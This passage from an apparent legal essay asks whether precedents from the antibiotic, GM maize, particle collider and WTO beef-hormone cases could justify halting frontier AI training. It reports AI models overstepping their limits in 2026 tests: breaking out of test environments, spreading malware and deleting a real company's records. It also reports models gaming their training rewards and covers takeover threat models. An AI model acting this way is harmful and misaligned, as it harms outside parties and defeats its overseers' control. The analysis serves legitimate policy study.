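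In all four incidents, the evaluators gave a model a hacking exercise with a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. One model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. One of the four models was an early checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model), and another was an internal research model.

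Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had already disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

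After these incidents, a host government could hardly argue that no informed observer would foresee a model under test harming outsiders. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It first attributed the incidents largely to operational failures, then concluded that the models had also been reckless and had discounted evidence that the targets were real. In a simulated repeat of the worst incident, the model involved took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It remains doubtful that such harm counts as "physical" under the 2001 articles, since the victims suffered intrusion and lost data.

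The incidents are much weaker evidence about training itself. The harm came from running models with hacking tools and an open connection, not from the computation that adjusts their weights. However, reinforcement learning runs the model as part of training: the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software strengthens whatever succeeds. A badly isolated training environment could therefore in principle lead to the same kind of harm. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity, including reinforcement learning, and found no further incident as severe. It also looked for a cause of the misbehaviour in its training methods and found no single one.

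Isolating the test environments from the internet is the obvious remedy, and it is cheaper than a halt. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off as intended. Under the Rio wording, a government should normally require this isolation before it considers stopping a training run. The argument is not conclusive, because OpenAI's case shows that isolation can fail. Anthropic is also an interested party, although it has given the independent evaluator METR wide access to check its account. Restricting these tests would also leave regulators with less evidence about what models can do.

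### Other legal routes

The law on computer attacks does not depend on physical damage. It builds on the ICJ's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel*, which held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. In 2015, a UN group of government experts adopted a version of this rule for computer networks as a voluntary norm, but states still disagree about whether the rule binds them. The Oxford Process, an informal group of international lawyers, has published several statements on how the law applies to cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories. According to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, the group also plans to address AI. Its statements are expert opinion, and a rule they propose can become custom only if states accept it.

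If a government learned that a model in one of its data centres had broken into a foreign company's network, the cyber rule would give it good reason to intervene at once. The rule is much less useful against training, because a half-trained model has not attacked anyone. The duty also depends on what a government knows, so it fits badly with precaution, which deals with risks that are still uncertain.

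Research on dangerous pathogens is a closer comparison. A laboratory may make a virus more transmissible to study it, and the harm would come later through accident, theft or deliberate use. An accidental leak easily satisfies the physical test in the 2001 articles, because infectiousness is a physical property of the virus. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that states can agree to prohibit making something as well as using it, since it forbids them to develop or produce biological agents that have no peaceful justification. But the convention depends heavily on purpose, and a company training a general-purpose model has an ordinary commercial purpose.

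Governments have sometimes paused pathogen research while they assessed its risks. In October 2014 the United States stopped new federal funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and lifted the pause in December 2017. The pause was a national decision about public money, and it covered a short list of experiments that officials could describe in advance. Dangerous research is more usually handled through secure containment, and the treaty on modified organisms treats contained use more leniently than release. The equivalent for AI would be to require strict security around training and testing, and to halt only the developers that could not provide it.

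Ordinary environmental law applies to the environmental effects of AI training. Large data centres use a great deal of electricity and often a lot of water, and their emissions fall under the duties that the ICJ described in its climate opinion. A government could require an environmental assessment or refuse permission to build. But these measures would address only the environmental harm. A developer that switched to clean power and recycled its cooling water would remove the objection and could then train the same model. A government that used water rules to stop a model it feared for other reasons would also invite accusations of pretext.

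## How little evidence is enough to act

Even if precautionary law covers the training of AI models, a government that wants to stop a training run still needs some evidence of danger. Precaution lowers the standard of proof but does not remove it. If it did, anyone could stop any activity by imagining a disaster. Treaties and courts have described the minimum evidence required in several ways, but the differences matter less than they first appear.

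### The wording of the thresholds

The lowest-sounding threshold comes from the 2011 opinion of the ITLOS seabed chamber, which tied a sponsoring state's duty of diligence to "plausible indications of potential risks". A risk is only a possibility of harm, so a potential risk is even less certain, and the indications of it need only be plausible. The chamber did not explain who must find the indications plausible.

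The OSPAR convention's test is whether there are "reasonable grounds for concern" that substances or energy entering the sea "may" cause harm, in the text that the publisher RELX reproduces. Public anxiety would not be enough, because an outsider can check whether the grounds are reasonable.

The courts of the European Union (EU) seem stricter, since they do not allow an authority to restrict a product over a "purely hypothetical" risk. But they were deciding whether an authority may ban a product over its maker's objections, while the seabed chamber and OSPAR set out when a state must act, even if only by monitoring more closely. It makes sense to expect firmer evidence for a ban. A training halt is much more like a ban than like monitoring, so the EU cases are the better guide to how much evidence a halt would need, although EU law does not bind the United States or China.

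### An antibiotic in animal feed

Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals gain weight faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced. It is a streptogramin, a class of antibiotics that doctors also use to treat human infections. From the 1970s, many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, mostly through food, making medicines of the same class ineffective. By 1998, the World Health Organization and other bodies had recommended ending this use of antibiotics. Nobody had yet proved a link between the feed and resistance in humans, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), which reprints the court's press release.

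Denmark banned virginiamycin on its own territory, relying mainly on a Danish Veterinary Laboratory report that warned resistance could pass from animals to people. According to *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the laboratory also admitted that there was no acute threat to public health, because Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The European Commission consulted its scientific committee on animal nutrition, which replied in July 1998 that the Danish data did not justify a ban and that a full risk assessment was impossible without figures on how much resistance came from livestock.

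A week later Denmark submitted an experiment on live rats with new evidence of transfer. The committee said only that the experiment contained no new information. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed anyway. It called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research.

Pfizer asked the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, to annul the ban. It argued that the Council had sought zero risk and put politics before science. It also argued that Danish doctors had treated the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics could replace any that failed, and that the resistant bacteria endangered only patients with weak immune systems. In September 2002 the court rejected all these arguments. The judges noted that resistance was appearing worldwide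 and is "virtually irreversible". They also reasoned that doctors need several antibiotics to choose from and that the Council was entitled to protect vulnerable patients.

The court limited both how much evidence can be demanded and how little is enough. An authority need not have conclusive proof that a danger is real or serious, because waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of precaution. But it cannot act on "mere conjecture" that nobody has scientifically verified. The evidence on virginiamycin fell between these limits. The Council could point to three scientific studies and a credible biological route by which resistance could pass from animals fed the antibiotic to hospital patients. But it had no figures for how often this happened or how many patients would suffer.

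The Council had also overruled its own expert committee. The court allowed this because the committee only gives advice, while politicians are responsible for deciding how much risk society should accept. But an authority that departs from expert advice must give reasons that meet at least the same scientific standard as the advice. Segnana thinks this strikes the right balance. It does protect companies from bans based only on public mood, but the protection is fairly weak because the judges would intervene only if the Council had made a manifest error.

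Alpharma, which made another of the banned antibiotics, bacitracin zinc, lost its case on the same day, though there was even less evidence against its product. The scientific committee had given no opinion on bacitracin zinc. The court let the Council rely on research into related antibiotics and ban the use in feed of the whole group of antibiotics that doctors also used. A government deciding whether to halt a planned training run would be in a similar position, because it would have only earlier models to reason from.

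### Modified maize in Italy

A year later the EU's highest court further explained how a real risk differs from a hypothetical one. Monsanto and other companies wanted to sell flour and other foods made from genetically modified maize. They used a simplified procedure that did not require a full risk assessment for foods "substantially equivalent" to ordinary ones. Italy suspended trade in the foods in August 2000. Its national health institute had found traces of modified protein in them but had concluded that they did not appear dangerous (Dąbrowska, *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market*). The Commission's food committee then found that Italy had given no specific scientific grounds for believing the foods endangered health.

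In *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia SpA and Others v Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri* (2003), the European Court of Justice held that a country may suspend a food even when the data are too poor for a full risk assessment. The country must have "specific evidence", rather than general reasons, from which it can reasonably conclude, using the most reliable science available, that the suspension is necessary. The court required no more than this partly because the foods had received only a limited safety check and partly because the suspension was temporary. It left the Italian court to apply the test to Italy's ban. Dąbrowska thought it would be hard to find that the foods failed the equivalence test, since not even the Italian government had stated in the case that they were a risk to health. The General Court was still citing the rule against acting on hypothetical risks in January 2024.

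Both reasons for leniency would help a government that halted a training run, since nobody would have fully assessed the model beforehand and the halt could be temporary. The government would find it harder to meet the demand for specific evidence. A minister who said only that more capable models are more dangerous would be in much the same position as Italy, while one who had a test result about a particular ability in a particular model would be closer to Denmark's position.

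### The Large Hadron Collider

Antibiotic resistance is a serious but limited harm. The lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, were about an unlimited harm with almost no evidence behind it. Before CERN switched the machine on in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create small black holes that could swallow the Earth. Others feared "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might turn the planet into a lump of dense "strange" matter (Cartlidge, 2010, *Law and the end of the world*). The CERN physicists Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) reviewed these possibilities and found no risk. Cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying the Earth, and some very dense stars could not exist if such black holes were able to destroy them.

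Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider went to court in several countries. In the United States, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, argued that CERN and its backers had not shown the collider to be safe. A judge dismissed the case in September 2008, and Wagner's appeal failed in 2010. The appeal judges held that a speculative fear of future harm gave Wagner no right to sue, and noted that the US government did not control CERN. They did not decide whether the collider was safe. According to Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider*, Sancho still considered the case a success because he believed it had pressured CERN into a safety study.

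Germany's Federal Constitutional Court dealt with the evidence much more fully. A German woman living in Zurich wanted her government, as a member of CERN, to press for lower collision energies until experiments had disproved the danger. She believed that, in the worst case, the Earth had less than five years left. She lost in the administrative courts, and in February 2010 a chamber of the constitutional court declined to take up her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

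Much of its reasoning favours precaution. The greater the possible harm to life, the less likely it has to be before the state must protect people. If a scientific project might lead to an apocalyptic harm, current science must rule out that outcome for practical purposes. If experts discuss an intelligible way a catastrophe could happen, or at least cannot fully rule one out, the state must take suitable precautions. If the state is helping to create the risk, it must stop. Read alone, that last rule would come close to requiring a government to halt its own AI project.

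But the judges held that a person who demands protection must first show coherently that a danger exists, even when the feared harm is the destruction of the Earth. The woman had relied partly on a general distrust of physical theory and on ideas such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. She had also described a chain of events made up for this one experiment, which nobody could test independently. The judges added that a person cannot call on the state to disprove a warning instead of giving reasons to believe it. The few scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most physicists ruled out the models' premises. If such warnings were enough, an opponent could stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it.

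A serious objection to this way of dealing with extreme risks is that a safety argument may itself be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in a paper that used the collider as its example. If physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one in every thousand such calculations contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake matters far more than the calculated figure. The court accepted that scientific knowledge is always open to correction, but concluded that everyone in a technological society has to live with some remaining uncertainty, and that judges should not replace a government's careful assessment with their own. That seems reasonable for the collider, where cosmic rays provide a check that does not depend on one theory, but there is no comparable natural record for AI.

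The judges also distinguished the collider from nuclear power, the subject of two of the court's earlier rulings. In those cases everyone agreed that radioactivity could kill, and the dispute was about whether engineers could contain it. The fear that AI will help someone make a biological weapon is more like the nuclear cases, because nobody doubts that such weapons kill, but it is uncertain how much a particular model would help.

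### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards from its own safety policy. These safeguards are meant to make it harder to misuse the model for weapons capable of mass casualties or to steal its weights. The company had not determined that the model needed them, but Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need" and adopted them as a precaution. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

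In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its policy calls for extra safeguards. It did so though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that threshold.

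In all three cases the company had finished training the model and went on to release it, so the decisions are precedents for safeguards, not for halting training. Each company also set its own threshold, and no court reviewed its evidence. Companies can also change voluntary policies. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of weakening its promises at about the time it announced the Opus 4 safeguards.

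The decisions could still matter in a legal dispute, because it would be awkward for a host government to call a danger fanciful after the developer had spent money guarding against it. The developer could fairly reply that taking a precaution is not an admission of danger, and that courts would give companies a reason to be less careful if they treated it as one.

### Which findings about AI would count

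When a developer says it cannot rule out a danger, the strength of that claim depends on why it is uncertain. The statement by itself sounds very like the argument that failed in Germany, where the scientists in the minority said only that nobody had refuted their models. Anthropic was uncertain because its model had done well on tests of the ability in question, which is evidence about that model. If another developer were uncertain because it had run no useful tests, a court would probably say that a ban on that basis rested on a hypothetical risk.

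A government should still have some duty to act when a model hasn't been tested, because otherwise developers would benefit from not testing. The German judges required the state to use the sources of knowledge available to it and to have experts assess the risk. A government that learned of a powerful model with no useful test results would therefore have good reason to order tests, and perhaps a short pause in training while experts ran them, but much less reason to order an open-ended halt.

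The half-trained model in the earlier example is a stronger case. Its test results concern a specific ability, and other testers could repeat the experiment. The results also suggest how harm could occur, through a novice following the model's instructions. That would probably be enough for "plausible indications" and for "reasonable grounds for concern". Experts' objections to the test would not necessarily defeat the case, since the Council's own scientific committee had also found the Danish evidence inadequate. WTO law has its own approach to disagreement among experts, and it does not count the theoretical uncertainty that always remains.

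It is less certain that the same results would justify stopping the run. Under the Monsanto ruling, the evidence must support the particular measure as well as the existence of a risk. An alarming score might justify tighter security around the weights, or a delay until a second team had repeated the test. To stop the run, a government would also want evidence that the danger could arise before anyone could intervene, for instance because the weights were easy to steal.

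The evidence is weaker still for a run that has not started. The court's reasoning about bacitracin zinc suggests that a government could extrapolate from earlier models of the same kind. It could do so with some confidence if researchers had tested the forecasting method on a comparable increase in computation. The method described earlier worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. If the planned run used a hundred times as much, a prediction that the model would acquire a particular dangerous ability would be much closer to conjecture.

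Human extinction is the claim for which it is hardest to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus about it and that most experts who warn of it do not call it likely. They also cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The collider's opponents never had support on that scale, so a court could not dismiss the warnings as isolated. It would still want to know the researchers' reasons, because the number who are worried does not establish that they are right.

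In the testing incidents of 2026, models broke into outside systems and did damage, so part of what people fear has already happened on a small scale. The evidence that a model could go on to evade every attempt to shut it down and then overpower humanity comes more from argument and laboratory tests than from real events. That evidence may well meet the German court's requirement of an intelligible route to harm that experts discuss, which would oblige a government to take some precautions. It would be a weaker basis for halting all frontier training under the EU test, because the government would need specific evidence about the models it was stopping. A government would have a stronger legal case for halting one training run over an alarming weapons test than for halting every run to prevent extinction, even though extinction would be far worse.

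## EC–Hormones and reliance on a minority of scientists

Experts would probably still disagree about test results alarming enough to make a government consider a halt. The EU's courts let the Council overrule its own scientific committee on antibiotics. WTO judges have said more about when a government may rely on a minority of scientists, mainly in a long dispute over hormones in beef. They were applying the SPS Agreement, a WTO treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health. The treaty does not cover AI training, so its rules would not bind a government that ordered a halt. But the rulings are among the fullest guidance international judges have given on how good minority science must be to justify a restriction.

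### Six hormones and an import ban

Many farmers in the United States and Canada give cattle hormones to make them grow faster. Three of the six hormones in the dispute (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) occur naturally in animals and people. The other three (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA) are synthetic. In 1981 the European Communities (EC), as the EU was then known at the WTO, restricted hormones in livestock but let member states keep allowing five of the six for growth while it studied them. In 1988 it banned those five for growth as well and barred imports of meat from cattle treated with any of the six.

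The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO in 1996. Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement requires governments to base health measures on a risk assessment, meaning an evaluation of the potential for a specified harm from a specified source. The EC could cite several scientific reviews, including two by JECFA, an expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies, but these had found the hormones safe as long as farmers followed good veterinary practice. A WTO panel ruled against the ban in August 1997. On appeal, in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the Appellate Body reversed two of the panel's three findings but agreed that the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment.

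### Precaution and the duty to assess risk

The EC could have called its ban temporary, because Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement allows provisional measures when the evidence is insufficient for a risk assessment, but it told the panel that it was not relying on that article. Instead it argued that precaution had become customary law, or at least a general principle of law, and that Article 5.1 therefore did not require scientists everywhere to agree on whether a risk existed or how large it was. Canada replied that precaution was not yet law but conceded that it was an "emerging principle".

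The Appellate Body thought it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to settle the precautionary principle's status in international law. It held that the principle could not override Article 5.1 in any case, because the SPS Agreement does not make precaution a defence for measures that otherwise break its rules. The Agreement includes precaution only in particular provisions, such as Article 5.7 and each government's right to choose more protection than international standards offer.

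The WTO judges let precaution have some influence on how panels weigh evidence. A panel deciding whether a government has enough evidence should remember that responsible governments "commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" when the damage to health could be irreversible, such as death. It is hard to say how much this helps governments, since the EC lost even though the risk at issue was cancer. The passage probably means that a tribunal should be lenient towards a limited assessment of a deadly risk, but cannot excuse a government for having no assessment. If a future AI treaty required a risk assessment before a halt, a government could not use precaution to skip it.

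### How uncertain a risk can be

The panel had treated the "potential" for harm as the probability of harm. The Appellate Body disagreed, because "potential" means only that something is possible, while "probability" suggests some degree of likelihood. A government therefore does not have to show that a risk reaches any minimum size. The Appellate Body confirmed in a second ruling ten years later that a government need not express the risk in numbers.

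Scientists can never prove that a substance will not harm anyone, but the judges agreed with the panel that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not a risk that a government can assess under Article 5.1. The German judges in the collider case reasoned similarly. A minister who defended a training halt by saying that nobody can prove the next model safe would be relying on the same kind of uncertainty.

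The EC had more success in arguing about which dangers a risk assessment may cover. It had argued that some farmers would misuse the hormones and that inspectors would struggle to catch them. The panel excluded such problems as matters of policy, but the WTO appeal judges held that a risk assessment may cover dangers to health "whatever their precise and immediate origin". They said governments should consider risk "in human societies as they actually exist" as well as in the laboratory. This ruling helps the case for halting AI training much more than the International Law Commission's articles do, because the articles probably exclude harm that depends on someone else's decision to misuse a model.

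However, the EC had submitted only one study that systematically discussed abuse and control, and it set out a theoretical framework without investigating what farmers or border inspectors actually did. Many accounts of how AI could go wrong are similarly theoretical. A plausible story about a terrorist using a model would be a start, but an assessment would also have to examine what the terrorist could already do without the model and where the model's help would make a difference.

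### One cancer in a million women

In the best-known passage of its 1998 report, the Appellate Body held that a risk assessment need not reach a single conclusion or adopt the majority's view. It may set out the mainstream opinion alongside divergent ones, and the disagreement may itself indicate scientific uncertainty. Most governments usually follow the mainstream, but "equally responsible and representative governments may act in good faith" on a divergent opinion from qualified and respected sources. Relying on a minority is easier to defend when the risk threatens life and seems clear and imminent. The European Commission singled out this passage when it welcomed the report, even though it had lost on the ban itself.

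The EC had a divergent opinion of this sort from Dr Lucier, one of the panel's own expert advisers. He told the panel that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. He estimated that perhaps several thousand of those cases were linked to oestrogens from all external sources, and that one would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogens for growth. The Appellate Body calculated in a footnote that up to 371 people in the EU might therefore get cancer. It seems to have applied a rate for women to the whole population of 371 million, so about 185 would be more accurate.

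The panel had dismissed Dr Lucier's estimate partly because it was so small. The WTO appeal judges rejected that kind of reasoning but still found the estimate inadequate because of the evidence for it. Dr Lucier had not claimed to base it on studies, by him or under his supervision, of hormone residues in meat from treated cattle. Other scientists had done such studies and had reached the opposite conclusion. Being in the minority would not have ruled out his opinion.

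The rest of the EC's evidence failed for a related reason. The EC had submitted a 1987 survey by the International Agency for Research on Cancer and several articles showing that hormones of these kinds can cause cancer. The Appellate Body accepted that this evidence established a general risk, but found that it was not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand" because it did not cover residues in meat. Lawyers call the need for evidence about the particular risk at issue the specificity requirement.

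The EC had even less evidence on MGA. It argued that research on progesterone should count because MGA mimics it, but it had no study of how similar their effects are. The EU's court was later less strict about the antibiotic bacitracin zinc, when it let the Council rely on research into related drugs. The United States and Canada had assessed MGA themselves but refused to hand over their assessments because the data were confidential. The EC therefore lost on MGA partly because its opponents withheld evidence. A government that complained about a training run abroad could easily lose for the same reason.

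### Sanctions and a second case

The EC had until 13 May 1999 to comply. The day before, it announced that it was not in a position to lift the ban. Arbitrators put the annual harm to trade at US$116.8 million for the United States and C$11.3 million for Canada, and that summer both countries imposed 100% duties on European goods worth up to those amounts.

Meanwhile the EC had commissioned 17 new studies. Its scientific committee reviewed the evidence in 1999, 2000 and 2002 and concluded that oestradiol-17β might start tumours as well as help existing ones grow, and that nobody could therefore set a safe level. In September 2003, a new directive permanently banned meat from cattle treated with oestradiol-17β and provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with the other five hormones while the EC looked for better information. The EC then declared that it had complied. When the United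 States and Canada kept their sanctions, the EC brought a case against them.

The second panel found that the new bans still broke the SPS Agreement. The Appellate Body reversed those findings in October 2008 in the WTO's *United States* (2008), a report named after the country defending its sanctions. The panel had questioned six scientists. Where they disagreed, it had sometimes followed the majority and sometimes the view it thought most specific and best argued. The Appellate Body said that the panel had in effect decided for itself what the best science was, which was not the panel's job.

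Two of the six scientists advising the panel, Drs Boisseau and Boobis, had helped prepare the JECFA evaluations that the EC was challenging. Cho (2009), in *United States—Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC-Hormones Dispute*, quotes the judges' conclusion that it was "improper" to consult them. A tribunal hearing a case about AI would find it very hard to avoid this problem, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the developers, and many of the others have signed public statements for or against restrictions.

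### The test for minority science

The 2008 report sets out how a panel should review a government's reliance on a minority view. The panel first identifies the science behind the measure and checks that it comes from a qualified and respected source. The science and its methods must be rigorous enough for scientists in the field to regard the work as legitimate, even if most of them think it is wrong. The government's reasoning from the science must be objective and coherent, and its conclusions must "sufficiently warrant" the particular measure. The panel can ask its own experts for help with each of these points, but it cannot ask them whether they would have reached the same conclusion as the government.

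The EC assumed that there was no safe dose of oestradiol-17β, while the United States and Canada assumed that there was one, well above the amounts in meat. Dr Cogliano, one of the experts, told the panel that the evidence had not demonstrated either position and that the two sides were making different assumptions. The WTO appeal judges said the panel should have considered whether his answer showed that the EC's position had some acceptance among scientists.

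The judges kept the specificity requirement but explained it in a way that makes it easier to meet. A "risk of cancer" means little under the SPS Agreement unless it is tied to a cause, as in "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes". The EC therefore had to connect the possible harm to residues in meat, but it did not have to separate their effect from that of every other source of the hormone. It was enough that the meat was one contributing factor. The EC also did not have to run tests on people, which would have been unethical. The same reasoning would help a government facing a model that might assist in making a weapon. The government could not test the danger by letting someone build the weapon, and the model's advice would only ever be one of several contributions.

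The Appellate Body never applied its test to the hormone ban. It said the facts were too contested to decide whether the EC now complied, and it told the parties to start another case. *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again* (Böckenförde, 2008) reports that the ban and the sanctions both remained in place and that all three governments declared victory. The Appellate Body's report is therefore good authority for the test, but it is not an example of a government winning by relying on minority science.

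### Apples from New Zealand

The judges applied the method two years later in an appeal about apples, reported in the WTO's *Australia* (2010). Australia had kept out New Zealand apples since 1921 for fear of fire blight, a plant disease. In 2006, almost eight years after New Zealand asked again for access, Australian officials completed a risk analysis that would have let the apples in under strict conditions. New Zealand complained about 17 of these conditions.

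Australia had divided the route from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian outbreak into stages, estimated the likelihood of each, and combined the estimates. Where the evidence was limited, the officials relied on expert judgement. Australia argued that a panel should ask only whether each judgement fell within a range that scientists could consider legitimate.

The Appellate Body ruled against Australia, holding that governments may use expert judgement when the science is uncertain but must document how the experts reached their figures and tie them to whatever evidence exists. The panel had found that Australia's estimates for four of the eight importation steps lacked enough support. It had also faulted Australia's range for "negligible" events, zero to one in a million, and found that flaws in the method had magnified the risk. The Appellate Body upheld these findings and added that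 several flaws can together invalidate an assessment even if none would alone. *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* (Lewis, 2011) concludes that governments get more deference for their choice of science than for the reasoning they build on it.

That distinction makes sense for trade judges, who can follow an argument better than they can evaluate an experiment. But it may disadvantage governments facing new dangers, when the case for acting consists mostly of reasoning. *Of Apples and Oranges (and Hormones in Beef)* criticises the judges for offering no strong rationale for their standard, and argues that the standard should vary with the kind of risk. A more flexible standard would probably help a government that acted against AI, but it would also make protectionism harder to detect.

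### The settlement and the end of WTO appeals

The parties settled the beef dispute by trading market access, without agreeing on the science. In May 2009 the EU promised to admit 20,000 tons a year of duty-free beef from untreated cattle, rising to 45,000 tons in the fourth year, according to the US trade office (USTR, 2009). Canada later suspended its own sanctions in return for a further 1,500 tonnes (WATTAgNet, *EU, Canada announce deal to end dispute on hormone-treated beef*). By the time the EU set the total quota at 48,200 tons in 2012, the United States had also lifted its sanctions (RTTNews, *EU Tariff Quota Rule Ends Transatlantic Trade Dispute on Hormones in Beef*). In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve 35,000 tonnes of the main 45,000-tonne quota for American beef, phased in over seven years, according to an Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, 2019). These concessions in effect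 let the EU keep a precautionary ban on hormone-treated meat that it could not justify to the WTO's satisfaction, and the ban was still in force when the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-EU Beef Hormone Dispute* (2017) appeared.

A similar dispute today might never reach a final ruling. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of judges, and all seven seats are empty. Kanth (2026), in *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, counts the US refusal of 23 June 2026 as the 98th. The United States says in USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) that the WTO has not addressed US "fundamental concerns" about dispute settlement.

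A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a body with no members and leave the case undecided. The United States did so in February 2026 after losing a case about tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The EU, China, Canada and some other members have agreed to use arbitration in place of appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. If a country halted AI training at home and barred foreign models whose developers had not stopped, the exporting country might complain under the WTO's rules on services or goods. If the United States were on either side, the loser could probably prevent a binding result by appealing.

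### The split among AI experts

The people who warn of catastrophe from AI would count as qualified and respected. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training models on human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, according to Forbes Australia, Christiano saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Hinton and Bengio signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war.

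The sceptics are also well qualified. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. In 2024 he argued that language models were less intelligent than a cat, but progress since then has made that claim hard to maintain. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and this argument does not depend on how capable the models are. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict development.

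It is unclear which side is the minority. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Christiano's three-year forecast is probably a minority view, but many researchers think the risk is worth taking seriously. Under the WTO test, a government could rely on Hinton, Bengio and Christiano even if most of their colleagues disagreed.

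The rule protects a government that chooses to follow the worried scientists, but it does not stop another government from following LeCun. A country that wanted its neighbour to halt a training run would need a different legal basis, such as the duty to prevent harm.

### Whether general warnings would support a halt

A government would have more difficulty with the later parts of the test. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10% to 20%. This is an eminent scientist's personal estimate, not the result of a study of any particular model or training run. Legally it is in much the same position as Dr Lucier's one in a million, even though the number is vastly larger. The comparison is weakened by the fact that Dr Lucier's opponents had studied the exact question, while nobody has studies showing that the next generation of models will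 be safe. There is therefore less to set against Hinton's view, but his estimate is still not specific to any model or training run.

Christiano gave his warning because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and he fears that they are learning to game the grading. He at least proposes a cause, as in the smoking example, and researchers can test it. A government could check whether models trained by the same method behave this way and whether the behaviour gets worse as training continues. The testing incidents of 2026 might also be relevant, although Anthropic did not trace them to a single cause in training.

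Some arguments about AI risk have the same structure as Australia's apple assessment. In a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to reach about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He later raised the figure to more than 10%. Because he explained his reasoning for each premise, a panel could examine it. But the panel would want to know what evidence supports each figure, and several rest mainly on judgement. WTO law does not require such figures, so a government would do better to leave them out than to offer precise ones it could not defend.

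International scientific reviews would help, because a government may rely on someone else's risk assessment. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, found that some experts thought a loss of control within several years was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The second report concluded that existing systems could not yet cause such a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. Both reports describe the disagreement among experts, as the Appellate Body said a risk assessment may. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and asked it for yearly summaries that inform policy without prescribing it.

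These reviews are more like the cancer agency's survey than JECFA's work. They describe what general-purpose AI might do, whereas JECFA evaluates one substance at a time. No international body yet evaluates particular models or kinds of training run in this way. The nearest equivalents are national institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which test individual models.

Like the EU test, the specificity requirement would therefore make it easier to justify halting a single run because of an alarming test result than halting every run above a certain amount of computation. For the broader halt, a government would have to connect the danger to runs of that size. A finding that AI in general could escape human control would not be enough, just as a finding that hormones cause cancer did not settle whether treated beef does. The government would also have to show that results from earlier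 models apply to larger ones, a kind of link the EC lacked between progesterone and MGA.

A halt on a narrower class of training runs might have better prospects. Governments that wanted to stop training in which models practise breaking into computer systems with little supervision could point to the 2026 incidents and to Anthropic's simulated repeat of the worst one. A tribunal could hardly call that evidence general, though it might still prefer a milder remedy.

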